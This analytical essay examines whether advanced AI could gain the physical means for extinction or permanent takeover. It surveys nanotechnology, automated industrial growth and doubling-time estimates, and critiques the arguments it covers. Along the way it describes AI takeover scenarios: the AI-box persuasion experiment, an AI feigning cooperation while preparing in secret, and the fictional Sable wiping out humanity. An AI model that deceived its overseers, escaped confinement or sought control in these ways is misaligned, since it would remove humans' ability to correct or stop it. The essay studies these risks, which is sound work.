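# Physical-World Capabilities of Advanced AI in Existential Risk Analysis

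## Physical power in the debate over AI and existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. Philosophers, computer scientists and engineers have argued for decades over whether advanced AI poses one. Much of that argument concerns what goals an AI would have and whether people could control it. As software running in a data centre, an AI can write text, break into other computers and send instructions to machines, but it cannot by itself dig ore, spread a disease or keep a power station running. Anyone who claims that AI could cause human extinction or permanently take control of the future from humans therefore needs to explain how it would act on the physical world.

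Software depends on actuators, such as robots, machine tools, laboratory instruments and vehicles, to move matter. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute address this dependence in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 6*, the objections they answer include that an AI "stuck inside a computer" is no threat and that they are imagining "impossible sci-fi technology".

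In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, argues that the gap between cognitive and physical capability is narrower than it looks. Binder starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost. That work includes remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation, which require spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. A system with those skills can run machinery once someone connects it. The machinery has long been good enough, since human operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s.

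Actuators are already common. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 570,000 robotic arms, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, though most of the wheeled robots were vacuum cleaners. They estimate that manufacturers made only about 16,000 humanoid robots that year.

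An AI could also act through people. A Spectator reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares's book argues that a new superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task) would probably need humans to let it work at first. The reviewer describes a 2002 experiment by Yudkowsky in which a person playing a confined AI had two hours of online chat to persuade a gatekeeper to let it out. At least two gatekeepers agreed. Because a human played the AI and there were so few trials, the experiment is evidence of little more than that some people can be persuaded.

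### Extinction and loss of control

The standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which defines it as a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of the definition matters as much as the first. Bostrom calls sudden extinction a "bang" and has separate names for futures in which something survives but most of what was possible is lost. He lists a badly programmed superintelligence under both bangs and "shrieks", which are futures in which an advanced civilisation arises but realises only a narrow band of what would have been desirable. In the shriek case, a machine with faulty goals takes over and carries them out.

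In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), the AI researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger call an AI system "prepotent" if its deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and if no group of humans could stop or reverse the change, even in unanimous agreement. They call a system "unsurvivable" if it would make conditions unlivable for the human species. Every unsurvivable system is prepotent by definition, but people might survive a prepotent system without being able to stop it.

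These outcomes require different physical means. Critch and Krueger name three abilities that could make an AI prepotent: outdoing the world's scientists and engineers at research, copying itself and consuming resources too fast for anyone to intervene, and manipulating nations into handing over control of their resources. Manipulation needs no new hardware, because the people who now run the armies and power stations could keep running them.

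Extinction requires more, since something has to reach every human population or make all their habitats unlivable. Critch and Krueger think humans are most vulnerable through their habitat. Humans need oxygen, liquid water, a narrow range of temperature and pressure, and complicated food, while machines already work on the seabed, in space and on Mars. An AI that remade the planet for its own purposes would probably violate one of those conditions unintentionally, much as a planet picked at random would be uninhabitable. This comparison holds for an AI picked at random, and Critch and Krueger leave open how much careful design could improve the odds. The argument also applies only to an AI that already has the machinery to alter a planet. An AI that intended to survive human extinction would also have to maintain its own chips and power supply without human help.

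### A ladder of capabilities

The physical abilities that writers attribute to future AI differ greatly in how far they are from present engineering, so it helps to sort them into five levels.

1. Technology in use today. An AI that piloted ordinary drones would need nothing that factories do not already make.
2. Known technology at far larger scale. Binder describes an economy in which machines do all the physical work, including the work of building more machines. He assumes American production methods as they stood in 2017 and no new inventions.
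3. Technology that known physics seems to allow but nobody has built. The usual example is molecular manufacturing, which would build products by placing molecules with atomic precision.
4. Engineering on the scale of planets and stars. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that, when someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device.
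5. Effects that would need unknown physics. Bostrom mentions speculation that a particle accelerator might tip empty space into a state of lower energy, which would destroy everything in its path at the speed of light. He adds that the best current theories seem to make this impossible.

The evidence is weaker for more advanced capabilities. Drones can be counted, and national accounts can support an estimate of how fast automated factories might multiply, but calculations about molecular manufacturing can't yet be checked against a working general-purpose machine. More advanced technology is not always more dangerous, since an engineered disease could kill a great many people with relatively simple technology. An AI also might not gain these capabilities in order. Binder himself expects the assumption of fixed technology to fail within a few doublings of the automated economy, as AI minds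 come to outnumber human minds and change how production works.

Doubling time is how long a stock, such as robots or factories, takes to double. A stock that starts at *S* and doubles every *T* years reaches *S* × 2^(*t*/*T*) after *t* years. Binder calculates that the output of a fully automated economy could double roughly every year, which would make it about a thousand times larger in a decade (2^10 = 1,024). He thinks a doubling time of two years is closer to the truth for an economy that gave up fossil fuels, which would make output 32 times larger in a decade.

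The same arithmetic applies to yearly production. Denain and Rivière find that the output of humanoid robots has been doubling every six months and that of robotic arms every 98 months. At those rates, ten doublings would take five years for humanoids and about 82 years for arms. Neither number is much of a guide to a world with AGI. The humanoid trend starts from almost nothing, and Denain and Rivière think it is probably anomalous, since most buyers so far want the robots for research or marketing. Robotic arms are a mature product whose makers have had no reason to expand production quickly.

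### How physical technology entered risk analysis

People worried about machines taking control before anyone had a detailed idea of how they would do it. Critch and Krueger quote Alan Turing, who in 1951 thought people should at some stage expect "the machines to take control", and the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who in 1960 warned of machines that act too fast and irrevocably for anyone to intervene. Wiener's example was an automated bottle factory, equipped with actuators from the start, that keeps producing until its owner is bankrupt.

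Another worry was about machines that copy themselves. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), by Freitas and Merkle, cites writers who raised it in every decade from the 1950s on. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler gave the worry its lasting form. He described molecular machines, or "assemblers", that could build nearly anything, including copies of themselves. Freitas and Merkle credit him with the first warning of what people later called "gray goo": replicators that outcompete plants and crowd out the living world. In an interview with the funder Open Philanthropy (2015), Drexler explained that he meant the book to sketch roughly where the limits of future technology lie, and the book did not offer a forecast with dates.

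In a 1997 conference paper on war, archived by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, Mark Gubrud discussed assemblers together with "artificial general intelligence", one of the earliest uses of that phrase. He argued that rivals with self-replicating factories, or with military production run entirely by AI, would each feel pressure to start arming first, and that once their forces were in close contact, the first to strike would have the advantage.

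Bostrom's 2002 paper listed these dangers alongside nuclear war and asteroids. He ranked the ways intelligent life might suddenly end by rough probability, as a basis for discussion rather than a firm claim. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, nuclear war second, badly programmed superintelligence fourth, and gray goo, an accidental nanotechnology disaster, sixth. He ranked misuse first because he thought a destructive replicator would be considerably easier to build than a defence against it, and because its makers would need neither rare isotopes nor large plants that inspectors could find. He worried less about accidents because responsible engineers have many ways to prevent them.

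His short entry on superintelligence addresses physical power in one clause, saying that the machine annihilates humankind "assuming its enormous intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so". He does not argue for the assumption there. Elsewhere in the paper he considers one familiar way this could happen, and regards the chance that robots of roughly human ability would exterminate people in a conventional war as extremely small. He does expect superintelligence to greatly speed up progress in nanotechnology, and he counts this in its favour because it would shorten the dangerous interval between the first replicators and adequate defences. By contrast, *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, written two decades later by the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), treats AI's power to speed up science and technology as the main source of alarm.

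Specialists in the 2000s gave molecular nanotechnology and AI similar weight. For *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) asked participants at an Oxford conference for their best guesses about disasters before 2100. The median estimate was a 5% chance of extinction from molecular nanotechnology weapons and the same from superintelligent AI. The median chance of at least a billion deaths was 10% for nanotechnology weapons but still 5% for AI, so respondents may have thought an AI disaster on that scale would leave no survivors. Sandberg and Bostrom advise taking the results with "a grain of salt". The survey was informal and left out people who skipped a question, some of whom may have meant zero.

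Nanotechnology, which ranked with AI at the top of a list in 2002, still appears in this literature, but now mostly as something AI might deliver. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) includes it with bioweapons and drone swarms among the destructive technologies that rapid AI progress might bring.

### Three questions and four views

People debating these capabilities tend to conflate three questions: whether a capability is possible, how soon after AGI it could arrive, and whether the argument for AI risk depends on it. An answer to one does not settle the others. A device may be physically possible and still take a century to develop, and proof that nobody will ever build it would not reassure someone worried about engineered disease.

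Nielsen first asks whether there is a cheap and simple way to destroy the world, leaving AI aside. He has readers imagine putting the question to an all-knowing oracle. The answer depends on physics and on what people can already make, and intuitions about it vary widely, even among scientists. As a loose precedent, Nielsen cites bacteria that evolved modern photosynthesis about 2.4 billion years ago and gave off oxygen that very likely poisoned much of the other life on Earth. He then asks whether a superintelligence could find such a recipe if one existed. He is extremely concerned that it could, but he grants that the gap between present and complete knowledge may be large enough to keep the recipe hidden.

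Nielsen lists three barriers that would slow even a superintelligence: the difficulty of the thinking, the cost of equipment, and the need for experiments. Even very clever physicists had to build a huge accelerator to find the Higgs boson. Estimates of how fast growth could be are also easy to mistake for forecasts. The person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion to be possible but "say very little about its likelihood". That seems fair, since governments or owners may keep growth well below the maximum rate.

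By 2013, people who worry about AI were debating whether molecular nanotechnology was the best way to present their case, in an online thread called *For FAI* (short for "friendly AI"). One commenter replied that nanotechnology was just one example out of a dozen, and that with so many options an AI would probably achieve at least one. The strength of this reply depends on whether the options are independent. Suppose there are twelve and each has a 10% chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^12, or about 72%. If all twelve depend on overcoming the same obstacle, such as slow experiments, the chance may be little better than 10%.

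There are four views on these questions. The first, held by Yudkowsky and Soares, is that a superintelligence would soon reach the limits of technology, and its designs would be so far ahead of human ones that people could neither contain it nor keep up. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that an AI that does not care about people would likely use the world's resources for its own ends, and that people would tend to die as a side effect.

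Binder expects physical power to grow through automated industry, as machines build more machines using methods engineers already know. He estimates that a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much as its rival, which is why he worries about military power and about governments that no longer need their citizens.

Others expect the physical world to slow AI down, because experiments take time, much working knowledge is in people's heads, and a new robot factory takes at least six months to build even in China. If they are right, societies would have years to notice what was happening and respond.

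The remaining view is that existing means, such as persuasion, drones or engineered disease, are enough to make the case for existential risk without molecular machines. Part of the reasoning comes from Critch and Krueger, who argue that an AI could threaten human survival without being superintelligent or even fully general.

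## The view that superintelligence would soon reach the limits of technology

Yudkowsky and Soares think that human technology is far from the limits that physics sets, and that a superintelligence would close most of the distance quickly. They argue that living cells prove molecular machines can exist, and that evolution left much room for improvement. People have narrowed the gap between existing and possible technology by thinking and experimenting, so a mind that thought much better and faster would narrow it sooner. They conclude that it is easier to predict where technology would end up than how it would get there.

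### Bostrom's earlier version

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom similarly argued that the first superintelligence would probably quickly develop any technology that people could then foresee. His examples included molecular manufacturing, which he thought would make possible self-reproducing interstellar probes, an end to ageing, and weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power. He reasoned that a superintelligence would be better at research than any human, and possibly than all humans together.

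Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) turned this into a fuller account of how an AI might take over. The relevant chapter, which Katja Grace summarised for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 8*, lists six "superpowers": improving one's own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation can do combined. An AI might need only one or two superpowers to begin with, since a system that excelled at AI research could build the skills it lacked. It might then prepare in secret while pretending to be cooperative, and act openly once nobody could stop it. Muehlhauser and Bostrom, in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, compare people facing such an AI to chimpanzees, who cannot negotiate with humans.

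Grace also quotes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Bostrom starts by observing that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous physical power. Davis points out that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect, so a superintelligence might be to a person as an elephant is to a mouse. A participant in the reading group suggested that human power may come mostly from storing and passing on knowledge, which need not depend on general intelligence.

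Davis's objection is a good reason to doubt that more intelligence always brings more power. It is a weaker objection to the narrower claim about technology, because an AI with Bostrom's research superpower would by definition out-invent everyone else. But greater intelligence may or may not be enough to give an AI that superpower.

### Living cells as a lower bound

In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares begin with algae, which are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide that can double their numbers in less than a day. Like all cells, algae contain ribosomes, which read genetic instructions and assemble whatever protein the instructions specify. Proteins can in turn build things that are not made of protein, such as bone. Programmable machines that copy themselves are therefore physically possible.

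Yudkowsky and Soares treat cells as a lower bound on what is possible, just as birds once showed that flight was possible. They think this bound is low because natural selection is slow and can't plan ahead. A mutation that improves reproduction by 3% takes 768 generations on average to spread through a population of 100,000, and it has only about a 6% chance of spreading at all. Improvements that need several changes at once are even harder. If a useful feature needs five genes, each carried by a tenth of the population, only one organism in 100,000 (0.1^5) will have all five, so selection can rarely act on the combination.

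The nerve that connects a giraffe's brain to its throat, for example, runs all the way down the neck and back up, a distance of about fifteen feet. The route was direct in fish, and no series of small, individually useful changes would have shortened it as necks grew.

Evolution also had to work with weak materials. The forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at best a tenth as strong as the bonds in diamond or iron. Yudkowsky and Soares think this weakness is part of why proteins evolved so readily, since small mutations can alter a loosely held structure without ruining it. An engineer doesn't need that property and could choose stronger materials.

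To suggest how much room there is above the lower bound, Yudkowsky and Soares cite a 1998 design by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas for an artificial red blood cell, a microscopic pressure vessel made of diamond or corundum. Freitas calculated that the vessel could withstand 100,000 atmospheres, assumed a pressure of only 1,000, and found that it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as natural red cells of the same volume. Nobody can currently build such a vessel. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this design might fail, but they don't think that matters much, since engineers need only one design that works.

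The best historical precedent for this view is a 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman. Feynman calculated that all the books ever written, about 10^15 bits of information, would fit into a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide if each bit took 100 atoms. He knew 100 atoms would be enough because DNA uses only about 50 per bit. Computer memory has since shrunk enormously, as his calculation suggested it could, but more than sixty years of well-funded human effort have not reached the density he described. A 2-terabyte memory card holds only about 1/57 as much as his cube, in a storage element almost five times as wide.

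Commenters in the 2013 thread *For FAI* were already disputing how much the example of living cells proves. One who works in biology argued that cells show what molecular machines are really like. Cells use a few dozen standard building blocks, work in water, spend a lot of energy on upkeep and constantly make mistakes. The commenter estimated that about 10% of the large proteins in a human body have a wrong amino acid somewhere. This is far from the rigid, atomically exact machinery that Drexler described. Another commenter replied that a jet goes far beyond anything a bird can do. The biologist partly agreed, but noted that jets, unlike birds, depend on concentrated fuel and a large industry.

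Cells prove that programmable, self-copying machines can work in water with a good supply of nutrients. The case for much stronger or more precise machines rests on calculation, because nobody has built a general-purpose one.

### Thinking faster than experiments run

In *The Problem*, which sets out its current position, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asks readers to imagine a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. Ten thousand weeks is about 192 years, so MIRI concludes that such an AI would make two hundred years of scientific progress every week. MIRI expects the AI to win a war against humanity for the same reason a 21st-century army would defeat an 11th-century one.

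The arithmetic supports two hundred years of thinking, but not necessarily two hundred years of progress. MIRI concedes a paragraph later that new technology often needs cycles of testing, and that thinking 10,000 times faster would not necessarily produce technology 10,000 times faster.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the problem with a shopping trip in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another of the book's online supplements. Suppose the trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times as fast. In general, if thinking takes up a fraction *p* of a project's time and an AI thinks *s* times faster, the project speeds up by a factor of

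1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If thinking is 99% of the work and *s* is 10,000, the project goes about 99 times faster. Further gains in thinking speed would then add almost nothing, because nearly all the remaining time is spent waiting for tests.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a clever enough thinker can reduce the waiting too. It might find the answer in old data, replace a slow test with a quick one, or run many rough tests in parallel. It might also skip the test by building a device that works whichever theory is true. People already do some of this when tests are expensive. Software engineers try things constantly and fix what breaks, whereas the designers of space probes plan for years and pack as many experiments as they can into one launch. MIRI expects an AI to approach every project as the probe designers do, and to favour very small machines or engineered microorganisms because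 experiments at that scale run faster.

Their main scientific example is general relativity. They argue that careful thinkers could tell Einstein's theory was right before astronomers tested it during the solar eclipse of 1919, because it already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. They also point to the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule and did most of its mapping in the last two years, with improved methods and equipment.

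These examples show that thought can replace some experiments, but they don't show how many. Saving two years out of fifteen is modest, although the people who did it were thinking at human speed. General relativity is also a favourable case, because a planet's orbit follows from a few equations. The original *For FAI* post, whose author has a background in materials science, points out that the basic equation of quantum mechanics gets much harder to solve with each particle added. Someone may know the laws perfectly and still need an experiment to find out what a complicated molecule will do. Yudkowsky and Soares call their view that the testing phase need not be very long a "best guess".

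### Chapter 9 and the "easier call"

Chapter 9 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a superintelligence reaching the limits of physical possibility. In the book's story, as The Spectator's reviewer summarises it, an AI called Sable makes tiny machines as strong as diamond. Solar cells darken the sky and crops fail. Small fusion generators copy themselves every hour, and the planet heats up until the oceans boil and everyone still alive dies. Sable then spreads into space.

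In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, the authors list the speculative technologies in the chapter:

- artificial ribosomes and other molecular machines
- botulinum toxin, which is real, with a delivery method that is not
- extracting hydrogen from stars in order to fuse it more efficiently
- using the oceans as coolant
- computers powered by the whole output of a star
- quantum computers

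Small quantum computers exist and researchers are working on artificial ribosomes, but nobody has a practical plan for mining a star. The authors say it is hard to predict exactly which technologies a superintelligence would develop, but they consider it "an easier call" that whatever it developed would run close to the physical limits.

People can estimate the limits of a technology without predicting the many design choices they would have to get right to forecast a particular machine. For example, physicists can calculate how much energy a kilogram of hydrogen would release through fusion without knowing what the reactor would look like.

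But the easier call combines a prediction about where the limits are with a prediction that a superintelligence would get near them. Physics supports only the first, and the second depends on the argument about thinking and testing. *The Power of Intelligence*, an online essay, observes that people often assume a superintelligence's power would be practically unbounded, even though the laws of physics would still constrain it. Some technologies are also already close to their limits. Large electric generators convert well over 90% of the mechanical energy they receive into electricity, so no designer could double their efficiency. The limits argument is strongest in fields where present technology is still far below what physics allows.

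Yudkowsky and Soares do not rest their whole case on chapter 9. They write that it "doesn't actually matter" how close a superintelligence could get to the limits of technology, and that the chapter is partly meant to convey the stakes. The takeover story in Part II of the book deliberately leaves out any general ability to do atomically precise manufacturing. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at more than 90% unless governments respond aggressively in the near term, and that estimate doesn't depend on AI reaching those limits. A review in Lawfare argues that the book doesn't settle whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

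### The chess analogy

A person playing against the chess program Stockfish can be nearly certain of losing without being able to predict any of its moves. Anyone who could reliably predict them would play as well as Stockfish. *The Problem* extends this comparison to the world, quoting the computer scientist Stuart Russell's description of it as "a larger chess board" on which machines may one day make better moves than people.

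Chess ratings show how lopsided such a contest can be. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal gives a rating of 2853 for Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, and an estimated 3549 for Stockfish 14. Under the standard formula, the weaker player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)),

where *d* is the difference in ratings and a draw counts as half a point. A difference of 696 gives about 0.018, so Carlsen could expect roughly two points from a hundred games. As titotal notes, the formula is crude for very large gaps. Yudkowsky returned to chess in *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025), a parable about one of the best players in a small town who takes it for granted that he has reached the top tier. People near the top of the range they know can easily underestimate how far the range extends.

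The chess analogy works only if both sides know the rules and skill decides the result. Both are true of chess, but chess also gives the two sides equal armies. In a conflict with a new AI, humans would start with nearly all the soldiers, factories and power stations. A strong chess player who starts without several pieces can lose to a weak one, so the skill gap has to be weighed against the material gap.

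Humans can also change some of the rules during a conflict. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of titotal's post gives the example of an attempt to wreck an economy with counterfeit money. The commenter suggests that the government could use tax and bank records to restore people's earlier balances, then issue a more secure banknote. MIRI thinks the open-endedness of real life favours the stronger side. It argues that people might anticipate a hundred kinds of attack and still cover very little of what a superintelligence could try.

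The more basic objection is that physical systems are harder to simulate than board games. MIRI mentions that AlphaGo Zero, starting with no knowledge of Go, learned to beat every human in three days. This was possible because a computer can simulate a game of Go perfectly with very little computation, so the program could practise against itself almost without limit. No such simulator exists for a new material or an altered cell unless somebody already understands it very well.

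Those who use the analogy answer that unknown rules favor the better learner, because when neither side knows how some part of nature works, the side that learns more from each observation will gain an advantage. Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* illustrates this with humans as the superintelligence. People see the stars begin to flicker in patterns, and from very little data they work out the physics of a larger world beyond their own. The story is weak evidence because Yudkowsky decided how much the flickering would reveal.

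The reply is a good answer, though, to the question of who would win. Slow experiments would also hold back human researchers, and winning depends on being ahead of them. Reaching the limits of technology depends instead on how much information an AI needs in total and how quickly it can get that information from the world. A superintelligence might stay far ahead of humans for decades without coming near those limits.

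The philosophy paper *Chess and Antirealism* draws a different conclusion from the chess analogy. It argues that if the best human players lose to computers, they probably don't understand how to make winning moves, and that this gives good reason to think the best human theories about unobservable things are wrong. The last step seems doubtful, since grandmasters who lose to Stockfish still know the rules of chess perfectly. If the conclusion were right, it would also weaken the limits argument, which relies on human physics to identify the limits.

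### Whether naming a technology weakens the case

*For FAI* accepts that a smarter-than-human AI could take control of the Earth, and objects only to saying that it would do so with molecular nanotechnology. That is a "burdensome detail", which makes a story more vivid but less probable. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a superintelligence could defeat humanity by some means, and a 25% chance that, if so, it would use molecular machines. The chance of the full story is then 0.4 × 0.25, or 10%. The full story can't be more likely than the bare claim, even if a reader finds it more convincing. The post adds that the nanotechnology claim will put some readers off, and that its author would have dismissed the whole field as science fiction if that claim had come first.

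The reply in the thread, that nanotechnology is one option among a dozen, means only that something in a wider class of inventions would work. The writer Gwern argues that a technology fails only if every way of achieving it fails, which is why the Manhattan Project pursued several routes to the atomic bomb in parallel. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise expect a superintelligence to find "some technology at least as powerful as nanotech", which could be true even if nanotechnology proved impossible.

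This answers the objection about probability if writers make claims only about the wider class. But the example still matters, because nanotechnology is also part of the evidence that the class has any members. Someone who comes to doubt nanotechnology should become somewhat less confident about equally powerful alternatives that nobody has described. Gwern's examples, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, both succeeded, so they provide little evidence of how often parallel attempts all fail.

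### An end point without a date

Bostrom has hypothesized that if scientific and technological work never stops, it will eventually produce every capability that the laws of physics allow. The EA Forum describes this hypothesis in its entry on the *Technological completion conjecture*. The conjecture gives no date and doesn't require AI. Human scientists working at their present pace might reach that limit after many thousands of years.

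Yudkowsky and Soares need their further claim that an AI could do without most slow experiments to conclude that superintelligence would reach the limits of technology soon, rather than just eventually. *The Problem* warns that the Earth could become uninhabitable within a few months once an AI was multiplying its machinery. A commenter on the version posted to LessWrong objects that its conclusions depend on very fast takeoff speeds, and asks whether people might have three years to work with AIs of nearly human ability before stronger ones arrive.

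If the limits argument is sound, a superintelligence that kept developing technology would approach the limits of physics and eventually go well beyond what living cells can do. The argument does not settle whether this transition would take a century or only months, which would leave people almost no time to correct a mistake.

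## The view that physical power would grow through automated industry

Some researchers try to estimate when rapid physical change could happen by asking how fast existing factories could multiply without human workers. Their estimates assume that AI can run ordinary machinery and that owners reinvest most of what the machinery produces, but they don't depend on superintelligence or new physics.

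Davidson and Hadshar call the result an industrial explosion in *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025). They label the paper a "rough research note" and say they are less confident in its methods and conclusions. Binder's 2026 series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses far more data and gives a similar estimate of the starting speed.

### From guided workers to very small machines

Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to begin after AI starts speeding up AI research, and to proceed more slowly than that speedup. Once a company has trained a capable AI, it can run millions of copies immediately, whereas building millions of humanoid robots would take years, even with a perfect design. Companies also have plenty of records of office work to train on, while data on physical tasks is expensive to collect.

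At first, people would still do the manual work, with AI telling them how. Workers might wear phones with cameras so that an AI could watch and advise them in real time. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this guidance would make workers about twice as productive and that better-run firms would add a factor of three. Another factor of two would come from office workers who move into manual jobs after AI takes over their old ones. These factors multiply to 12, which they round to about 10.

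That estimate seems high for a stage with little new machinery. The factor of three comes from comparing top firms with average ones, and top firms probably owe part of their lead to better workers, whom the estimate has already counted. Twice as many manual workers would also need more equipment. On the other hand, AI guidance might raise people's performance above the best seen today.

Robots would then replace the workers. Factories would make parts for machines that make other machines, so the network of factories would reproduce as a whole, though no single robot would copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots could initially double in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling.

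Growth would speed up from there, because products usually get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them. If robots become half as expensive to make, the same factories can turn out twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. Judging by other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the cost to halve after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. Suppose it takes three doublings, their figure for the economy as a whole. The first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months and the next three nine months, so any number of doublings would fit within six years. The economists Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, call growth that would reach infinity in a finite time a "Type II growth explosion", though real growth would hit some physical limit first.

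Davidson and Hadshar look at living things to guess where that limit lies. They expect the last stage to use very small machines, and possibly molecular manufacturing, because small objects are quicker to build. Some bacteria double their numbers in hours but are probably too simple to rebuild an industrial economy. Fruit flies have brains and can double in days under ideal conditions, and rats can double in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

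They check this against the trend in costs. If humanoid robots used 100 watts each, 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power 10^14 of them, about a billion times as many as manufacturers have made so far. Depending on how quickly costs fell as production grew, the doubling time would shrink from a year to a few days, a few hours or less than a second. The last result is absurd, which suggests that extrapolating these cost trends across a billionfold increase is not very reliable.

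The comparison with animals shows that fairly complex things can copy themselves within weeks, but it is weaker evidence about an economy. A rat colony doubles in six weeks only if it has food that other organisms have already made, whereas an automated economy would have to mine its own ore and generate its own power.

### Where the one-year figure comes from

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time in two ways, both of which assume today's machines and plenty of AI to run them. One method compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, US manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. Dividing the capital by the value added per year gives a doubling time of about two years. (The note gives these figures in billions, which must be a slip, since Binder puts the country's private physical capital at about $27 trillion.)

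Simple division assumes that new factories produce nothing until the doubling is complete. If they started work immediately, capital would grow at a continuous rate of 2.6/5.4, or 0.48 per year, and the doubling time would be

ln 2 / 0.48 ≈ 1.4 years.

This version overstates growth, because factories take time to build. Both versions ignore wear. If a tenth of the capital wore out each year, the growth rate would fall to 0.38 and the doubling time would rise to 1.8 years. Both versions also leave out the mines, railways and power stations that supply manufacturers, and these would have to double too.

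Davidson and Hadshar rely partly on judgement to lower their estimate of the doubling time from two years to one. They think skilled AI control could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. They also expect the gain from running factories day and night to outweigh the labour costs they left out of the division.

Davidson and Hadshar's other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock, and as well as the best human workers, might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If the robot cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that cost is for robots built in existing factories, and building new factories within months would be very expensive. They therefore raise the estimate to between one and two years, then lower it to about a year because AI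 would also replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price. They put less weight on this method.

Both methods assume that AI would make production much cheaper or more efficient, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Davidson and Hadshar also give inconsistent estimates of the initial doubling time, which they put on the order of a year in the main text but at "a few years" at the end of the appendix.

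### How fast an economy could copy itself

Binder fills the biggest gap in the factory calculation by including suppliers. He uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project America's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. The latest detailed tables, for 2017, cover 402 industries. Binder's technical calculation uses the 398 sectors in which he can match a product to the industry that makes it.

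The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow if it reinvested all its output. The condition is

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*

where *x* is the list of what every industry produces in a year. For each dollar of output, *A* gives the goods an industry uses up, *D* the replacements for its worn-out equipment, and *K* the stock of equipment it needs. The last term is the new equipment required for every industry to grow at the same rate *g*. Solving the equation with positive output in every industry gives both the maximum growth rate and the mix of industries that can sustain it.

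Consider an economy that makes only steel and machines:

- Making $100 of machines uses up $50 of steel.
- Each dollar of yearly steel output requires $1.50 of machines.
- Each dollar of yearly machine output requires $0.50 of machines.
- A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

To make $100 of machines a year, this economy needs $50 of steel and a stock of $75 + $50 = $125 of machines. Of the $100 of machines made, $12.50 replace worn-out ones and $87.50 add to the stock. The growth rate *g* is therefore 87.5/125, or 0.7, and the economy doubles in ln 2/0.7 ≈ 0.99 years. If each machine needed a human operator, growth would stop when the operators ran out.

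The growth rates in Binder's series imply the following doubling times, in years. Each row includes the costs from the rows above it. "Emergency running" means working around the clock, as in wartime, with normal stops for maintenance.

| Included in the calculation | Emergency running | Every hour of the week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free labour | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Cost of robots and computers | 0.9 | 0.55 |
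| Mining and fuel extraction need twice the capital | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Robots make little difference to the doubling time because they would be cheap compared with what they produce. Binder assumes a mass-produced robot body would cost $30,000, which it would pay back in about six weeks if it replaced labour at $30 an hour. Even if robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the economy would double in about 1.5 years under emergency running. Once Binder sets aside Ireland and the United Kingdom because of data problems, less detailed tables for the United States and 15 other rich countries give broadly similar results, with doubling times from 1.0 years in France to 1.8 in Germany.

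In his later article, Binder estimates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. That figure seems to leave out delays and scarcer resources, since the doubling time in the table is more than two years when they are included.

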